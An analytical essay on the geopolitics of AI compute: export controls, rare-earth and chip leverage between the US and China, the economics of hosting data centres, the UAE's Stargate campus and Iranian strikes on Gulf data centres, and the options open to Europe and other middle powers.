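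In late September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. On October 9 China announced rare-earth controls that closely resembled the foreign direct product rule, requiring licences even for some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce on October 30, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) sets out the American suspension, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027.

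China thus won a pause in a major American restriction and probably helped bring back the H20. It did not get the controls on chipmaking machines lifted or prevent the November rule on renting chips, which Washington issued days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It is less clear whether rare earths helped China get the H200. Trump approved the chip only five weeks after the truce, but McGuire attributes the decision partly to fears that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor.

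China's leverage should decline as other countries build refineries, but building them takes years. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers complete American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic, but argues that mineral reserves and pre-approved suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage. Stockpiling these materials is practical because a chip factory needs much less of them than an economy needs of oil.

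### Taiwan's chips and a supply shock

In theory, few governments have more economic leverage than Taiwan's. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which include processors, and its company TSMC earns 70 percent of all foundry revenue, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of the world's economic output, or almost $6 trillion a year.

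Taiwan has trouble using access to chips as leverage against a great power. It relies on the United States for arms and on American companies for much of TSMC's business, and cutting off chips to China could provoke an attack. It has tried to pressure a less powerful country, South Africa, which had ordered Taiwan's unofficial embassy to leave the capital. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, but it suspended them two days later, saying that South Africa had asked for talks.

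Taiwan's chips may be more useful as a deterrent. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) ask whether chokepoints in the chip industry prevent war, since an invasion could destroy factories the attacker depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* advises Washington to make this argument to Beijing. American export controls weaken the argument somewhat, because China has less to lose in Taiwan if it already cannot buy the most advanced chips made there.

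China would still have a lot to lose. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. The estimate covers chips throughout the economy and comes from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Epoch AI uses the tables to model a shock in Taiwan and an economic separation of the two countries.

As a simplified example of this calculation, suppose chips make up 2 percent of the cost of a car, and other electronic parts make up 10 percent. If chips account for 30 percent of the cost of those parts, they add another 3 percentage points, bringing the car's total dependence on chips to 5 percent. Repeating this for every industry and weighting each by its size gives a figure for the whole economy.

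China's large manufacturing sector probably explains much of the difference. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and about a tenth of America's. If only manufacturers used chips, and all depended on them equally, China would be 2.5 times as exposed as America. But chips' share of costs can understate the damage from losing them, because a factory can't finish a car that is missing even one cheap chip.

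The American AI industry, which gets its leading processors from Taiwan, is much more vulnerable than the American economy as a whole. A long blockade could hurt China's economy more than America's and still stop the growth of America's stock of AI chips. Which country gave way first would depend partly on whether each country's leaders cared more about jobs now or about AI several years later.

### Cutting off a model

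Governments can also withhold access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In October, Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Earlier that month, Trump had issued an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government early access to new models. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

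A company that uses an American model over the internet can lose access the same day, so a cutoff takes effect much faster than the loss of a chip supplier. The 19-day interruption showed foreign governments that Washington could cut them off to extract a concession, although that was not its purpose in this case.

Cutting off access to American models would put only limited pressure on customers, because they could switch to open-weight models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if Washington cut off access often, it would drive customers to its main rival.

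### When a threat works

A government under pressure compares what it would gain by giving in with what the concession would cost. It has a reason to give in if

*p* × *c* × *T* > *D*

Here *c* is the yearly cost of going without the goods, *T* is the number of years needed to replace them, *p* is the chance that conceding restores the supply, and *D* is the cost of the concession. Suppose a shortage costs a country $50 billion a year and would last four years, for a total of $200 billion. If there is only a one in four chance that the seller would keep its promise to restore the supply, conceding is worth at most a quarter of that total, or $50 billion.

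The controls of October 2022 could slow China but gave it little reason to change its behaviour, because Washington wanted to hold back China's AI and armed forces and named no concession that would bring the chips back. With *p* close to zero, even a very damaging shortage gives no reason to concede. China has a reason to reduce *T* instead, and has been trying to do so ever since by building its own industry.

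China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 came much closer to succeeding as a threat. Washington could meet the demand by suspending a rule it had issued weeks earlier, so *D* was small. The April controls had done quick, visible damage, and China had shown that it could resume shipments.

In the 1980s the United States also tied its pressure on Japan to specific demands. According to Kumar, it used trade and geopolitical pressure to destroy Japanese competition in chips. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign ones. Japan depended on the United States for its defence and for much of its export trade, so by refusing it could have lost far more than chip sales. The United States' leverage was access to customers rather than access to chips, which Japan already made very well.

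Chips give Washington less leverage over China. Existing chips keep running, so a cutoff would do harm only gradually, and Beijing would have to give up a great deal to meet the demands that matter most to Washington. Washington's frequent reversals also make its promises less believable. It blocked the H20, then allowed it within three months, and it restricted renting less than a year after approving the H200. A Chinese company that built its business on American chips would have to expect another change.

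The same threat could work much better on Malaysia or Singapore. Neither can make advanced AI chips, and Washington is asking for things they can do without giving up much, such as checking who owns the companies that rent computing power in their data centres.

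## Can a country gain power by hosting data centres?

Malaysia and Singapore have large data centres, but the United States can still pressure them because their chips come from abroad. Many governments nevertheless expect hosting to make them stronger. Few countries can create a leading AI developer or build an advanced chip factory, but many can offer the land, electricity and money that owners of AI chips need in growing amounts.

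### What a good site is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries to find out which countries have the most to offer. The data centre is filled with Nvidia GB200 chips, which the owner replaces every four years. The model adds up twelve years of income from the chips and the value of the business at the end, then subtracts the costs of equipment, construction, power, staff and taxes. It discounts future money by about 6 percent a year. In the United States, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

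| Setback for an American site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| The state withdraws its usual tax breaks | $338 million |
| A moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

Delay costs so much mainly because the owner has to wait for the income. If $10 billion arrives a year late, and each year of waiting takes off about 6 percent, the loss is

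$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) = $570 million

That is close to the model's figure. An AI developer that gets its chips a year late also falls behind its competitors, and the $550 million does not include that harm.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes first in the ranking and the United States second, followed by Finland and Canada, with India fifth and Germany last. The order largely follows how long a project takes to go from approval to running its first chips, which is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to connect data centres first, while German developers wait for space on one of Europe's most congested grids.

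The top-ranked sites differ little in value. An Emirati site is worth only 3.5 percent more than an American one, and a year's delay would drop the United States to fifth. The model also assumes that a data centre earns the same everywhere, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that cloud companies charged 23 percent more in South Korea. By their estimate, 5 percent more revenue adds 8.5 percent to a site's value, so a lasting 23 percent premium would add nearly 40 percent and could lift South Korea to first place. New data centres would probably bring those prices down, but the calculation shows that customers matter more than land or cheap power.

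The ranking also assumes peace in the Gulf. In a short-war scenario, projects start six months late, construction costs 10 percent more and insurers charge 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year. This makes the Emirati site worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In a long-war scenario, with twice the delay and twice the extra costs, the Emirati site is worth 7.8 percent less and the UAE falls to sixth. The war with Iran is now in its tenth month, so the long-war scenario is closer to what has happened. Even that scenario may understate the cost of insurance, because the same paper cites an estimate of $5 million for $100 million of war cover in the Gulf, five times the scenario's rate.

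### What a host can do with other people's chips

A host can tax a data centre, inspect it and require its owner to take local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the tax could become essential if AI shifts income from wages to company profits. A government can also keep its military models and data at home, where no foreign supplier can restrict access to them in a crisis. It has more bargaining power over a company that has invested billions in a local site than over one that sells its services from another continent.

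The host country's advantage fades as the chips age, because most of the investment is in equipment that the owner soon has to replace. A company that dislikes the host's demands cannot easily move the building, but it can install its next generation of chips elsewhere.

The boldest claim for hosting data centres is that it could give a country the kind of hold over the world's supply of compute that OPEC's members have over oil. In his 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions*, Anton Leicht asks whether any country could become an "AI oil state". As a rough guide, he suggests it would need 5 percent of the world's compute, since a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5 percent of oil production. Such a state could rent out chips at a profit, or raise prices by shutting down data centres for supposed repairs. It could supply compute to a large economy that had been slow to prepare for AI,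 much as Qatar offered gas to Germany after Russia invaded Ukraine. In a severe crisis between the United States and China, it could even change sides and take the chips with it.

Leicht thinks very few countries can do this, because it takes so much compute and because high energy prices and regulation hold back building in places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. He expects the UAE to manage it, and perhaps Saudi Arabia. He adds that even a country with enough chips for all its own AI use has to keep importing new chips and models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence. They describe a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya as still largely foreign-run, and note that an AI system on a local server falls behind unless its developer keeps sending updates.

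The comparison with oil has two further weaknesses. An oil producer that pumps less can sell the remaining oil later, perhaps for more, but a data centre can never recover the income it loses while its chips are idle, which is nearly $200 million a month for a 100-megawatt site. The world's compute is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than oil production ever has. At that rate, the rest of the world would replace a missing 5 percent in about three weeks.

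A shutdown could still seriously harm the customers of a particular site, especially if the host timed it for a critical moment, such as the middle of a military campaign. Hosting therefore gives a government more power over the companies that use its data centres than over the world market.

Many of those companies are American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to autumn 2024. American companies operated 48 percent of them by value, and 56 percent of those meant for AI. Companies from the host country operated only 11 percent by value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify the operator for over a third of the value. An operator's nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its companies wherever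 they work, so in a dispute the host country and the United States could give an American operator opposite orders.

### The Emirati bargain

The UAE is the best test of whether a country can gain power by hosting data centres, because it has money, energy and a government that can build fast. The UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it and will run it with American partners. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia and costs $30 billion.

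A draft agreement allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, perhaps until 2030, with 100,000 a year for G42, according to Malay Mail (2025). In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It must also invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

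Under the terms described in the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies can use the UAE campus's computing power. G42 is also testing a system that lets American partners see in real time how its chips are used, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. With its customers restricted and its chips monitored, the UAE would gain little leverage over other countries from hosting the campus.

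Chips arrived more slowly than the draft suggested. The first licences covered American companies' data centres in the UAE but left out G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on conditions that the US Department of Commerce called "rigorous" in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The UAE's ambassador confirmed a first delivery of advanced chips in May 2026.

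In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries for export controls. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that only approved organisations get easier access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists Emirati support for the campaign against Iran among the reasons for the change. The UAE seems to have earned its better treatment at least partly as a military ally, a role that doesn't require hosting data centres.

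*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the campus's first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete by December 8. That was at least two months later than the date in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), but only about 19 months after the campus was announced, and during a war. On speed, the UAE has so far justified its top ranking.

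The UAE is much further from being an AI oil state. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, runs about 100,000 GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts. The same number of chips in Abu Dhabi would equal about 250,000 H100s, or half a percent of a world total of 50 million. Reaching Leicht's 5 percent would take ten times as much computing power. In 2025 he thought the UAE could have about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if everything went well.

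The remaining 4.8 gigawatts will be harder to supply. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

The UAE has some bargaining power because the United States is short of grid connections and public tolerance for data centres. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States must build in the Gulf to have more computing power than China. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that moving large data centres back would be slow and expensive, which a host could exploit in a diplomatic dispute. It adds that the United States might have to make new commitments to defend the sites. For the UAE, a small state across the Gulf from Iran, such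 a commitment could be worth more than any influence over the price of compute.

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but only 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, against about 50 in both the UAE and the United States, according to Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). Humain has sought bids for infrastructure at a 6-gigawatt campus in Riyadh, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* reports, but the first 100 megawatts of its Red Sea project are not due until 2028. The kingdom is also limiting its spending, so Humain is looking for outside investors. Building even half of the country's announced capacity by 2030 could cost $42 billion, including $32 billion of debt. If Saudi Arabia has to borrow that much of the money, its capital is less of an advantage than it seemed.

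### Within range of Iranian drones

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks also cut power to the buildings, and the fire-suppression systems then flooded some of the equipment. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

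Data centres are hard to hide and easy to disable. Brookings points out that losing the cooling system, transformers or generators can stop a whole cluster, so an attacker does not have to hit the chips. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video in which they claimed to show Stargate UAE on a map and wrote that nothing was hidden from their sight. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

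The UAE has since been revising its plans, six people told Reuters. The first phase will go ahead with extra protection, but the rest of the 5 gigawatts will probably be spread across the country instead of filling one campus. Officials are considering air defences, electronic jamming, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

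Dispersal limits the damage from each attack. If all 5 gigawatts share one campus, a strike on its power supply could stop everything, but if they are spread over 25 equal sites, the same strike stops 4 percent. The country then has 25 sites to defend, however, and distant sites work well for serving users but less well for training a single large model, which needs fast links between its chips. Brookings doubts that any of these defences would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones.

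The attacks also weaken the comparison with OPEC. A host's leverage depends on being able to take compute offline, but Iran showed that a neighbour with very few AI chips can do that too. Iran could even demand concessions from the UAE in return for leaving its data centres alone.

### Europe's late start

The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe have less computing power combined than Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana.

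The EU's main answer is a plan for up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest. The same month, OpenAI's Abilene site took its first delivery of Nvidia chips, and by December it was running as many chips as are planned for one Gigafactory. By June 2026, the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals, and nobody had started building a Gigafactory.

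If all five opened today with GB200 chips, they would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 percent of a world total of 50 million. If they opened a year later with the same chips, and the world's stock kept growing at its recent pace, their share would be 1 percent. At that pace, a public programme that takes three years to choose sites and suppliers will keep ending up with a smaller share than it planned.

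National governments have had more practical ideas. France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments in AI and identified twelve sites that already have land permits, plus four more near power stations that could connect to the grid almost immediately. Britain's "AI Growth Zones" are meant to bring grid connections forward by up to five years. Both plans address the delays that cost the most in the Carnegie model. Britain also offers discounted electricity, which addresses a smaller problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such discounts mostly waste public money because a working AI data centre is profitable without them.

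Building data centres faster would not by itself make Europe independent. France's largest venture includes a data-centre project worth over $30 billion with the UAE's investment fund MGX, and American companies operate many of Europe's existing sites. European firms can already rent computing power from abroad, so the best reason to build more data centres at home is to keep essential services running if foreign suppliers cut off access. Running those services takes far fewer chips than governments are trying to attract.

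### Choices for middle powers

Middle powers, here meaning sizeable economies without a leading AI developer, have four main ways to avoid depending completely on the United States or China. They can run AI models they control, negotiate guaranteed access to foreign ones, pool their resources, or make something essential to the AI industry.

A country can control a model cheaply if it needs AI for only a few sensitive purposes. Leicht distinguishes this from running AI for a whole economy, and training specialised models from training frontier ones. For sensitive uses, a country can download an open-weight model and adapt it. About a thousand H100-equivalents could have handled the Pentagon's language-model use on its busiest day in the Iran war. At the cost per H100-equivalent of Amazon's Indiana site, they would cost $50 million.

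Running AI for every worker in a country would be expensive. Germany has about 46 million workers. If each used 100,000 tokens a day, the low estimate for an hour's coding task, the country would need about 200,000 H100-equivalents, costing roughly $11 billion. At a million tokens a day per worker, it would need 2.1 million H100-equivalents, costing over $100 billion. It would also have to replace the chips every few years. Training a frontier model also takes researchers whom the leading companies are competing to hire. Leicht observes that nearly every attempt to catch up with the frontier has failed, even with plenty of money.

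He worries most about countries that buy chips without choosing any of these aims. Most of the middle-power projects he examined in 2025 involved 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than sensitive government work needs but too few to compete with American cloud companies.

Guaranteed access to computing power costs a country less than building its own data centres. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies signed an assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, that set binding rules on security, export controls and data. CNAS (2025) advises Washington to encourage other countries to rely on such access by helping them use AI applications, so that they want less frontier compute of their own. Relying on access suits a country that mainly wants its firms to use AI. But Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its best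 models for 19 days in 2026, so a prudent government would keep an open-weight model ready as a backup.

Pooling resources could give middle powers the scale they lack individually. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies led by the United States, in which Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, Australia sunshine and Norway capital. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China, but together with its main allies and India it generates well over what China does. Members would share in the growth of AI and have a say in its rules. But they could not use the coalition for leverage as OPEC's members used theirs, because the United States, the country they would most want to bargain with, would lead it. A coalition without the United States would be freer to bargain but would still need American chips, and to exert pressure its members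 would have to agree to shut down data centres that are often run by American companies.

A place in the supply chain gives a country more leverage than hosting data centres does. South Korea has no major AI data centre publicly known to be operating, yet two of its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The United States could replace a campus in Abu Dhabi with one in Texas or Finland within a few years, but it has no comparable substitute for Korean memory. However, South Korea took decades to build that industry, while a government that wants results before the next election can build a data centre in two years.
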